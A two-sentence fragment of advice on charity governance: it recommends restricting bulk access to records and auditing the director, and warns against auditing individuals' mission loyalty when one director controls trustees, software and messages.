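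If the charity can manage only two protections, it should restrict bulk access to records and audit the director. If an organization's director picks the trustees, chooses the software and can read everyone's messages, none of these designs will last long, so the organization should not run a mission audit of individuals.
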